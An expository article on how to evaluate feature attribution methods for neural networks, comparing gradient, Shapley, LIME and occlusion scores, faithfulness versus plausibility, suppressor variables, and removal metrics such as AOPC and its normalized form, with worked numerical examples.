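# Evaluating feature attributions when humans have no intuition for the correct answer

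## Feature attributions and why people judge them by eye

A feature attribution is a list of scores measuring how much each part of one input contributed to a model's output. The parts, or features, can be pixels, words, columns of a patient's record or pieces on a chessboard. For an image, software usually draws the scores over the picture as a heatmap called a saliency map. Engineers use attributions to debug neural networks, and many people hope doctors could use them to see which part of a scan led a model to its diagnosis.

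A model f takes an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns a number f(x), such as its score for the label "horse". *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a vector (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to f(x) relative to a second input x′, the baseline. The baseline represents the absence of the features. It is needed because people assign credit or blame to a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. For image models, the baseline is usually a black image.

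### How the main methods compute their scores

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the differences with a toy model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. If the investor puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, C is 115,000.

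**Gradients.** The simplest method takes the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, here 1.05 and 10. These scores tell the investor where an extra dollar would do the most good. (The original saliency maps for images plot the absolute value of this derivative at each pixel.)

**Gradient times input** multiplies each derivative by the feature's actual value, which gives 105,000 and 10,000. This reverses the plain gradient's ranking, but neither ranking is wrong, because the plain gradient measures sensitivity to small changes in the input and the product measures how much each feature contributed to the 115,000.

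**Integrated gradients.** In a network with curves and flat stretches, the derivative at x can mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is plainly the reason the output is 1. Their remedy is to average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

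$$a_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The flat example now gets a score of 1. The scores also always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

**Occlusion** sets one feature to its baseline value, runs the model again and records the drop in output. On images, this usually means sliding a grey patch across the picture.

**Shapley values.** These come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Start with every feature absent, add them one at a time, and note how much the output changes when feature i arrives. Averaging that change over all possible orders gives

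$$a_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where v(S) is the output with only the features in S present. In SHAP, the version that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, v(S) is the output one would expect on average knowing only the features in S. For a linear model with independent features this reduces to wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), the weight times the distance from the average. If the average investor had put in 80,000 and 3,000 dollars, SHAP would score our investor's two choices at 21,000 and −20,000. The second investment now counts against the total, because it is smaller than usual.

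**LIME** (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) makes many copies of the input with random features switched off (for images, patches of similar pixels turned grey) and runs the model f on each copy z. It then fits a simple linear model g to the outputs by minimising Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z′))², where z′ lists the features that z retains and the weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. The coefficients of g are the scores, and a limit on the number of features in g keeps the result readable.

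Other methods include layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network one layer at a time. The table compares the main methods on the investment model and on a second function from Sundararajan and colleagues, the smaller of two numbers, evaluated at the input (1, 3). The baseline is zero throughout.

| Method | 1.05x₁ + 10x₂ | min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) |
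|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.05 and 10 | 1 and 0 |
| Gradient times input | 105,000 and 10,000 | 1 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 105,000 and 10,000 | 1 and 0 |
| Occlusion | 105,000 and 10,000 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values | 105,000 and 10,000 | ½ and ½ |
| LIME | 105,000 and 10,000 | depends on the weights π |

On the linear model, every method below the plain gradient gives the same answer, and Ancona and colleagues proved that most of these methods must agree on linear models. With one small nonlinearity, the methods no longer all agree. Sundararajan and colleagues called it "somewhat subjective" to prefer their answer for the minimum over the Shapley answer, even though they had proposed their own method. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a heatmap means little unless those assumptions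 are stated.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

So a practitioner with a network and half a dozen methods will get several different heatmaps and has to decide which to believe. The usual way has been to look at them. According to the review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a third of the papers it covered on explaining AI systems offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few hand-picked examples, and 58% measured anything. (That was an improvement on earlier years.)

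People who judge attributions by eye are testing plausibility when they should be testing faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates these two properties, which people conflate when they call an explanation good. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a person, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model did. An explanation can have either without the other, and the worst combination is plausible and unfaithful. The paper gives the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds the accompanying explanation sensible, and takes it for the model's real grounds.

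Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of quality. A person who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also rule out human-supplied answer keys, because an attribution should also work on the model's errors, and a key that records which features the model should have used doesn't show which ones it used when it was wrong.

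People's opinions of an attribution ought to count when they understand the model completely, as they sometimes do. Lundberg and Lee relied on this when they tested SHAP. They told online workers a story about three men who earn money according to the best score any of them gets on a quiz. The men got 5, 4 and 0 questions right, so the group won 5 dollars, and the workers had to divide the credit. Shapley values split it 3, 2 and 0, and the workers' answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with its competitors. But this model can be described in one sentence, and nobody can understand an image classifier that completely. For a classifier, the test would only compare the attributions with people's ideas about the objects in the images, such as horses.

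### One heatmap, two possible faults

Suppose a heatmap for the label "horse" highlights the bottom left corner of the photograph instead of the horse. Either the classifier really uses that corner or the attribution method is wrong about the classifier, and the heatmap looks the same in both cases. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they turned to axioms because they could not think of an empirical test that distinguished errors in the model from errors in the attribution method or side effects of altering the input.

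The horse example is real. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) recounts that roughly one fifth of the horse images in PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of labelled photographs, carry a watermark in that corner. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes a classifier whose heatmaps marked the watermark as the most important feature. When the researchers edited the watermark out, the classifier stopped recognising the horse. When they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. The odd-looking heatmap was accurate, but the researchers had to edit the images to establish that. They also examined a deep neural network trained for the same task, and its heatmaps highlighted the animals. For the same photograph and label, a heatmap centred on the horse would therefore have been faithful to the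 network but not to the first classifier.

Ribeiro and colleagues built a case like this on purpose. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow, and the classifier learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it had labelled a wolf. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 suggested that it might be using the snow. After seeing LIME heatmaps that highlighted the snow, 3 trusted it and 25 named the snow. This is good evidence that an accurate, surprising map can be useful, but weaker evidence that the students could recognise an accurate map. If LIME had wrongly highlighted snow for a sound classifier, they would presumably have distrusted that classifier too.

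The opposite error, a false map that lines up with the object, is harder to notice because nothing prompts anyone to check. Objects tend to have sharp outlines and strong contrast, and some methods highlight those regardless of what the model does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) points out that even an edge detector, which uses no model, produces images strikingly similar to some saliency maps. *Feature salience* (2026) raises the same concern about medical scans. Brain lesions often stand out against the surrounding tissue, so a method that highlights whatever stands out will highlight the lesion and look right, whether or not the model relied on it.

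Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, list confirmation bias as a typical flaw in how attribution methods are assessed, because researchers compare the scores with what they expected to see. Ancona and colleagues argue that this favours methods that match human expectations over methods that reflect what the network does. In their own figures, the occlusion scores for one photograph concentrated on the main subject only when the grey patches were large. Someone choosing the patch size by eye could easily pick large patches and report that the model relies on the subject.

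They also describe a handwritten zero for which integrated gradients highlighted the empty middle of the digit and occlusion did not. When they deleted pixels in the order each method ranked them, occlusion's choices did more damage to the prediction at first, and integrated gradients' choices did more after about 20 pixels. Neither method was better throughout, even though highlighting the middle seems right because its emptiness distinguishes a zero.

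Expertise does little to prevent mistakes in judging models from saliency maps. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of user studies, describes the maps as valuable for spotting biased models, but also reports that some AI experts found one apparent bug from a few heatmaps and stopped looking for others. In another study it covers, some participants could not tell from the maps whether a model had used the image or a caption.

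### The pointing game and box overlap

Researchers have tried to make the visual check objective by automating it. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game, which counts a hit if the highest-scoring pixel in the map falls within a human annotator's outline of an object of the right class, and a miss otherwise. The score is the fraction of hits. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes two similar metrics. The energy-based pointing game computes the share of the map's total score that lies inside the annotated box. Intersection over union (IoU) converts the map into a box, then divides the area it shares with the annotated box by the total area the two boxes cover.

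These numbers are repeatable, and they are reasonable for Zhang and colleagues' purpose, which was finding objects. As tests of faithfulness, they have the same problem as judging maps by eye, because they still depend on a person's opinion of where the evidence should be. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the map for the label "father" concentrates on the child. They sensibly read this as a sign that the classifier associates fathers with children, but the pointing game would count it as a miss. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) makes the same criticism more generally, arguing that misses may be the most informative cases because they can reveal a model using something unexpected.

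A high score can also be misleading. Zhang and colleagues included a baseline that always points at the centre of the image, regardless of the model or the picture. On the PASCAL VOC test images it scored 69.5%, compared with 68.1% for LRP on one of their three networks, because photographers tend to put objects in the middle. On a collection of more crowded scenes, the baseline scored 27.7% and LRP scored 32.5%. Crowded scenes make the game harder, but it still measures agreement with the annotator.

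Some recent work labels the measurement correctly. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) scores heatmaps by their overlap with the lesions that radiologists have marked on mammograms, and calls the result plausibility. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Reliability of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for RhythmFormer Remote Photoplethysmography* (2026) studies a model that estimates a person's pulse from video of the face. It computes the share of each map that falls on skin, calls that anatomical plausibility, and tests faithfulness separately. There is strong reason to expect the maps to fall on skin, because the signal comes from blood moving underneath it. Even so, when a map highlights the background, the score doesn't show whether the model or the attribution method is at fault.

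### When nobody knows where to look

Judging a map by eye requires an expectation to compare it with, and viewers often have none. Neural networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors cannot reliably do, and chess engines choose moves that grandmasters struggle to explain. An eye doctor shown a heatmap for the retina network's prediction has no grounds for calling the heatmap right or wrong.

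In *The XAI alignment problem*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) asked neurosurgeons to assess heatmaps from a model that grades brain tumours. The surgeons preferred maps that left out part of what they considered important to maps that included regions they considered irrelevant, because the extra regions were confusing to interpret. A surgeon can explain why a patch of tumour is highlighted, for example because it shows enhancement, which indicates a high grade, but has no such explanation for a patch of ordinary tissue. If the model had found a real but unknown link between that tissue and the tumour's grade, the map would look to the surgeon just like a faulty one.

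A map that highlights the horse is evidence for a method only if the classifier actually uses the horse and a method that ignored the classifier would be unlikely to highlight it anyway. The first condition fails when the classifier relies on the watermark, and the second fails when the horse is in the centre of the image, where the dummy method points. In a retinal image, people have no obvious object like the horse to look for.

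Other checks don't depend on what the viewer expects to see. Researchers delete the high-scoring features and watch the output, scramble the model's weights, plant a signal in a known location, or test whether the attribution scores predict what the model will do next. Each check produces a number, which can look like proof as easily as a heatmap can. But a good result shows that the attribution is right only if certain assumptions hold, and those assumptions need to be identified for each check.

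## What an attribution has to match to be correct

Even an evaluator who sets aside all expectations about horses or retinas must decide which aspect of the model a correct attribution should match, because a list with one number per feature cannot describe everything the model does. Researchers have proposed different tests of faithfulness, and two reasonable tests can disagree about which of two attributions is better.

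Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace these disagreements to three choices that the general demand for an accurate attribution leaves open. Any test that runs a fixed model on altered inputs has to specify which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good result in each comparison, and how to combine the results into a single score.

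### Three tests with three winners

The test called infidelity treats the scores as predictions. It subtracts a random change I from the input and compares the drop in output that the scores predict with the drop that occurs:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(a) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(a^\top I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here a is the vector of scores, aᵀI is the predicted drop, and E averages over the random changes. Lower infidelity is better. On the investment model, the plain gradient has an infidelity of 0, because multiplying its scores, 1.05 and 10, by the dollars withdrawn gives exactly the capital lost. Gradient times input has a very high infidelity, because its scores predict a loss of 105,000 dollars for every dollar withdrawn from the first investment. Those scores are correct for a different question, but infidelity doesn't take that into account.

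Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the order of the scores, not their sizes. Comprehensiveness removes the k highest-scoring features and records how far the output falls. A large drop is good. Sufficiency keeps only those k features and again records the drop, but here a small drop is good because it means the top features could support the output by themselves. Averaging such drops over several values of k gives a score called AOPC. Another measure, faithfulness correlation, removes random groups of features and correlates each drop in output with the sum of the group's scores. Doubling every score doesn't change this correlation, but it would make a good infidelity score much worse.

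Shanklin and colleagues use an example with four features to prove that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can each reverse another's ranking of attributions. The output is 20 when all four features are present, and removing only feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1 respectively. When only two features remain, the output is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4. Infidelity here removes one feature at a time, and the other two measures use k = 2.

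| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B = (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C = (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A scores best on infidelity, B on sufficiency, and C on comprehensiveness. The tests disagree even though the model is ordinary, in that its output never falls when a feature is added. They disagree because features 3 and 4 can stand in for each other. Removing either one lowers the output by only 1 or 2, which is why A gives them low scores, but removing both lowers it by 19, which is why C does so well on comprehensiveness. A single score per feature can't represent both effects.

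More careful measurement would not help, because every number in the table is exact. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a shared but incomplete requirement. People complete it by deciding what a high score means, for instance that the output depends on the feature, or that the top features would be enough without the rest. This seems right for the three measures in the proof, but it is less clear for choices such as the baseline, which Shanklin and colleagues admit could be either part of the question or part of measuring the answer well. The proof shows that reversals can happen, but not how often they happen in real networks.

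### An input that only cancels noise

All of these tests compare the attribution with the model. Researchers disagree about whether matching the model is enough when the model uses suppressor variables. A suppressor is an input that is unrelated to the target but helps the model cancel noise in another input.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a minimal example. A model has to recover a signal z from two measurements, x₁ = z + d and x₂ = d, where d is a disturbance unrelated to z. For instance, x₁ could come from a microphone that picks up a voice and an engine, and x₂ from a microphone beside the engine that picks up only the engine. The best model is f = x₁ − x₂, which recovers the voice exactly. If z = 1 and d = 3, the inputs are 4 and 3 and the output is 1. With a baseline of zero, gradient times input, integrated gradients and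 Shapley values all score the inputs at 4 and −3, so the engine microphone gets a large score even though it records none of the voice.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that such scores mislead the people who use them. Their case rests on four premises:

1. People want attributions in order to check models and training data, to discover facts about the world, or to learn what to change to get a different outcome.
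2. For all of these purposes, people need a non-zero score to mean that the feature is associated with the target.
3. The best possible model often has to use suppressors, which have no association with the target.
4. Popular attribution methods give suppressors non-zero scores.

The premises about models and methods are mathematical, and they hold in the microphone example. Haufe and colleagues list gradients, LRP, LIME and integrated gradients among the methods that assign importance to suppressors, based partly on the proofs in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023). They also expect suppressors to be common. For example, a disease might depend on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model would use age to correct the reading. Lighting could similarly be a suppressor in photographs.

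Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how a reader could go wrong. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, and the glucose reading follows

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + \text{noise}$$

where C is the carbohydrate eaten in grams and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise. After 20 grams, healthy patients average 93 and diabetic patients 133, so a reading of 130 suggests diabetes. After 100 grams the averages are 125 and 165, and the same reading suggests health. A good model therefore lowers its estimate of the risk when breakfast was large, and the Shapley values for large breakfasts are negative. Somebody who knew nothing about diabetes might conclude that a big breakfast protects against it.

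Removal tests do not detect the problem. Setting x₂ to zero in the microphone example changes the output from 1 to 4, a serious error, so a removal test gives a better result to any method that gave x₂ a large score. Haufe and colleagues take this as evidence that the tests have the same flaw as the methods.

They add that no method can avoid the problem by analysing the model more closely. Suppose that x₁ is a shop's revenue, x₂ is its costs and the target is its profit. The best model is again x₁ − x₂, and with revenue of 4 and costs of 3 the scores are again 4 and −3. Here the score for costs is reasonable, because costs affect profit. The function and the input are the same as in the microphone example, so a method that uses only those must return the same scores in both cases.

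### What it means for a model to use an input

The reply is that the model does use x₂. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give the reasoning in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, though their topic was how SHAP should treat absent features. They treat an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output, and distinguish a real property of an object from the number someone feeds into the algorithm. Overwriting x₂ with zero and leaving the other input alone changes the output by 3, so a score of zero for x₂ would wrongly imply no change.

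Haufe and colleagues answer, using an example of the same form, that changing the suppressor in the real world has no effect on the output. If the engine gets louder and d rises from 3 to 5, the inputs become 6 and 5, and the output is still 1. They doubt that a model whose output is unaffected by the engine "uses" it in any ordinary sense.

Both sides have the arithmetic right. Overwriting x₂ changes one number inside the computer, while a louder engine changes both numbers. The score of −3 accurately describes what happens if the engine microphone breaks, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether the engine affects the result.

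The case against crediting x₂ depends on the premise about what people need a score to mean. Haufe and colleagues support it with plausible examples, such as a doctor who trusts a diagnosis of flu because LIME has highlighted the patient's sneezing. But they concede that a developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs a list of the inputs the model uses, which includes x₂.

Their formal version of the premise, the statistical association property, also has a drawback. A method has this property if it gives a feature a non-zero score only when that feature alone is statistically associated with the target. Martin and Haufe observe that some features are informative only in combination. Suppose two inputs are each +1 or −1 at random, and the target is their product. Neither input alone is associated with the target, but together they determine it completely. A method with the property would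 have to give both a score of zero. This objection matters most where people have no intuition, because people are most likely to have noticed the simple associations already.

Martin and Haufe propose cc-Shapley, a version of Shapley values that still credits features for what they contribute in combination but gives no credit to suppressors. Ordinary Shapley values measure how much a feature adds to what one has learned by observing the others, while cc-Shapley measures how much it adds when someone has set the others by hand. If a technician could set a patient's glucose to 130, the reading would carry no information about diabetes, so knowing about breakfast would not help to interpret it and breakfast would score zero. Computing this score requires knowing that diabetes and breakfast cause the reading and not the other way round.

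### True to the model or true to the data

A related dispute concerns inputs that a model ignores. Janzing and colleagues consider a model f = x₁ with a second input, x₂, that always equals x₁, where both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. Knowing only that x₂ = 1 is enough to infer that x₁ = 1, so the expected output in SHAP's original definition rises from ½ to 1. As a result, x₂ gets a score of ¼, the same as x₁, even though the model does not use x₂.

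Janzing and colleagues avoid this by fixing the known features and drawing the rest from their usual distribution, regardless of the known features' values. The unused input then scores zero. Researchers call the results interventional Shapley values and call SHAP's original kind conditional. SHAP's software already used the interventional calculation as a shortcut, and Janzing and colleagues think the theory was wrong not to use it too. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland argued for conditional values in risk management, because the interventional calculation runs the model on combinations of features that never occur.

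Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that interventional values are true to the model, conditional values are true to the data, and the right choice between them depends on what the attribution is for. They tested this with one example of each.

To support matching the model, one experiment trained a simple linear model to predict which borrowers would default on a loan. It ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value, then set up to ten features to their averages, one at a time in ranked order. The interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk much faster. This result is almost guaranteed, because a feature's interventional score in a linear model is by definition the change from setting that feature to its average. The experiment is better read as an illustration that a rejected applicant can use interventional values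 to find out how to change the bank's decision.

The experiment supporting conditional values is more informative. It used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the summed activity of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. The model being explained was a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the others. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because they gave some credit to genes that the lasso had ignored. But the difference was partly due to the choice of model. An elastic net, a related method that geneticists use more often, spreads its weights across correlated genes, which makes interventional values more useful for finding the relevant genes.

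Conditional values can also expose a hidden dependence. Chen and colleagues fitted a model of five-year mortality to survey data on 25,535 people and left out body mass index. Conditional values gave body mass index some importance anyway, because the included features, such as waist size, carry information about it. An auditor might welcome this if the omitted feature were race. (The authors note that a plain correlation analysis could reveal the same thing.)

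Conditional values do not settle the argument about suppressors, however. The table shows the results for the microphone example under four definitions, assuming that the voice and the engine follow independent normal distributions with mean zero and equal variance, and that the engine microphone's reading is a cause of the other reading.

| Definition | x₁ = 4 | x₂ = 3 | What the score describes |
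|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley | 4 | −3 | the effect of changing one number in the computer |
| Conditional Shapley | 1.5 | −0.5 | what each number adds for someone who may have seen the other |
| cc-Shapley | 1.5 | 0 | what each number adds when someone has set the other by hand |
| Association alone | 2 | 0 | what each number predicts without the other |

Conditional Shapley values are true to the data in Chen and colleagues' sense and still give x₂ a nonzero score, because the engine reading helps anyone who has already seen x₁. The two definitions that give x₂ zero have to give up completeness, and their scores add up to 1.5 and 2 instead of the output, 1.

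### Whether the purpose can decide

For some purposes the choice is easy. An engineer who wants to know what will happen if a sensor fails should use interventional values, and a biologist looking for genes to study should not, at least with a model like the lasso. The choice is less clear for "debugging", which covers at least two questions, since a developer may want to know which inputs the model uses or whether it relies on something it shouldn't.

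*Feature salience* makes this point about watermarks. A model may give weight to a watermark because it predicts the label, which is cheating, or because it obscures useful pixels and the model has learned to subtract it. An attribution method could highlight the watermark in either case. The researchers who pasted the horse watermark onto a sports car could tell these cases apart, because a model that was only subtracting the watermark should still have classified the image as a car. Their test is like making the engine louder, since it changes the picture and lets all the affected pixels change together. Haufe and colleagues raise the same problem for hiring. A model that gives weight to an applicant's sex may be discriminating or may be removing an effect of sex from some other input.

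They want designers to find out what users need to know, state it as a formal problem, and only then devise a method and test it, both by proof and on data with known answers. They complain that LIME's designers never defined which features LIME ought to highlight, so the important features became whichever ones the algorithm highlighted. They also acknowledge that nobody can formally prove that a formal problem captures what the users wanted, and they suggest that people from several disciplines agree on the problem. This still relies on human judgement, but people now judge which question to ask, which they can do without knowing what the heatmap should look like.

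Even a clear purpose can leave part of the choice open. American lenders who refuse credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing them with Shapley values. Their method compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and names the factors with the largest scores. Shanklin and colleagues ask which parts of this the purpose of the notice justifies. It does help with the baseline. The notice should explain why the bank refused the applicant instead of approving them, so the reference should be someone who only just qualified. (The bank's researchers illustrated their method with a much stronger profile, although the method permits a closer one.)

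Knowing an attribution's purpose helps less when features interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the predicted log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with room for two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the unnamed factors would help the applicant most, because that would remove the full 4. If the record of credit use contained a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

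Scoring each factor by the effect of correcting it alone would give the right result in this case but not in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so both would score zero. Shanklin and colleagues offer no rule that handles both cases, and say that a lender who uses the Shapley ranking should have to justify it.

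In the loan and breakfast examples, people can use ordinary knowledge to recognize a misleading score. They have much less relevant knowledge about the retina network. If the network used one patch of the image only to correct for the camera's brightness, a doctor could easily mistake that patch for a sign of the patient's sex, and nothing in the heatmap would correct the mistake. A doctor whose purpose is discovery should prefer a score that ignores the patch. But knowing the purpose isn't enough to compute that score, because cc-Shapley also needs causal knowledge, which in general researchers cannot recover from observations alone.

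When people have no intuition for the correct answer, claims about the model are easier to check than claims about retinas. Anyone with access to the network can overwrite a patch of a retinal image, run the network again and compare the outputs, without knowing anything about eyes. But the result is evidence only about the network, so a doctor who wanted to learn about retinas would still need evidence from patients.

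## Removing features and measuring the change in output

If a network relies on a patch of an image, destroying that patch should weaken the prediction. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) turned this idea into a test of heatmaps in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, and many removal metrics used today build on it. The test doesn't require anyone to judge where the network should look. It doesn't require the correct label either, because the heatmap explains whichever class the network predicted.

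### The procedure of Samek and colleagues

The test ignores the sizes of a heatmap's scores and uses only their order.

1. Divide the image into a grid of squares, nine pixels on a side, and rank the squares from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Overwrite every pixel in the top square with random values.
3. Run the classifier again and record how far its output for the predicted class has fallen.
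4. Leave that square as it is, overwrite the next one, and record the output again. Continue for 100 squares, which is about 16% of the image.
5. Repeat the sequence ten times with fresh random values, then average over 5,040 images.

The result is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image with k squares removed, L is the number of steps, and the angle brackets denote an average over images. On a graph of the output against the number of squares removed, AOPC is the average gap between the starting height and the curve. A heatmap that ranks the crucial squares first makes the curve fall early and gets a high AOPC.

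Samek and colleagues compared plain gradients, LRP and deconvolution, an older method that runs a network's layers in reverse. LRP, which co-author Sebastian Bach had helped to invent, scored highest on all three of their photograph collections, and deconvolution came second. On one collection, the gradient maps scored worse than a random ordering of the squares. That doesn't make the gradients wrong, because they measure the effect of small changes, and overwriting a square with noise is a large one. Samek and colleagues accept that gradients measure something slightly different from what their test does. They also point out that the classifier was trained on a different collection of photographs. On test images from that collection, gradients beat the random ordering, at least at first.

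### Deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two popular variants. Deletion replaces pixels with a constant colour, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measures the area under the curve of the predicted probability. Insertion starts with a heavily blurred copy of the image, restores the pixels in the same order, and measures the same area. A good heatmap has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Unlike the pointing game, both metrics are designed to keep human opinion out of the evaluation.

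Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, from the last section, are more common for text and measure nearly the same things. If all four metrics use the same replacement value and average over every step, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - \text{deletion}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - \text{insertion}$$

| Metric | What the evaluator does | Good score |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | removes the highest-scoring features first, averages the drop | high |
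| Deletion | removes the highest-scoring features first, averages the output | low |
| Sufficiency | removes the lowest-scoring features first, averages the drop | low |
| Insertion | restores the highest-scoring features first, averages the output | high |

Papers differ in how much of the input they remove and how often they measure the output. Samek and colleagues stop after removing 100 squares, while others continue until nothing is left. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) measures comprehensiveness at only four points, after removing 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words. Two papers can therefore report a metric with the same name but have scores that aren't comparable.

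### Two correct attributions with different scores

Even with identical details, the scores depend on the model as well as on the attribution. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrate this with two linear models of four inputs:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.0x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

Both models output 1 at the input (1, 1, 1, 1). When removed features are replaced with zero, the correct attribution for each model is its list of weights. The table shows the result of removing the features one at a time in the order given by these attributions.

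| | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Order, highest score first | x₄, x₂, x₁, x₃ | x₃, x₄, x₂, x₁ |
| Total drop after each removal | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 |
| **Comprehensiveness (high is good)** | **0.75** | **0.90** |
| Order, lowest score first | x₃, x₁, x₂, x₄ | x₁, x₂, x₄, x₃ |
| Total drop after each removal | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 |
| **Sufficiency (low is good)** | **0.50** | **0.35** |

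The second model scores better on both metrics, although both attributions are correct. It depends mostly on one feature, so its output falls sooner when that feature is removed and stays high longer when the others are removed. A wrong attribution for f₂ can even score higher than the correct one for f₁. Suppose an attribution for f₂ swaps the top two features, ranking x₄ first. The drops become 0.2, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, so comprehensiveness is 0.775, still above the 0.75 for f₁'s correct attribution.

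Interactions between features also affect the scores. Edin and colleagues consider one model that outputs 0.7 if x₁ or x₂ is present, plus 0.3 if x₃ or x₄ is present, and a second model that replaces both "or"s with "and"s. They tried every possible ordering of the features and found that the best possible comprehensiveness score is 0.6 for the "or" model and 0.925 for the "and" model. The scores differ because removing the first feature of a pair changes nothing in the "or" model, but removes the pair's entire contribution in the "and" model. The "or" model does better on sufficiency, where lower is better, with a best score of 0.325 against 0.65.

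Researchers often want to know whether some way of building or training a model makes it easier to explain. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that compared AOPC between models, and they think the conclusions may be misleading. Their experiments covered twelve language models and eight attribution methods. On short restaurant and shop reviews, the highest AOPC that any ordering of the features could reach was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first model but poor for the second.

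Their remedy, Normalized AOPC, rescales each score by the worst and best that any ordering could achieve for that model and input:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

The correct attributions for f₁ and f₂ now both score 1 on comprehensiveness and 0 on sufficiency, which is the best possible. The attribution with two features of f₂ swapped scores (0.775 − 0.35)/(0.90 − 0.35), or about 0.77.

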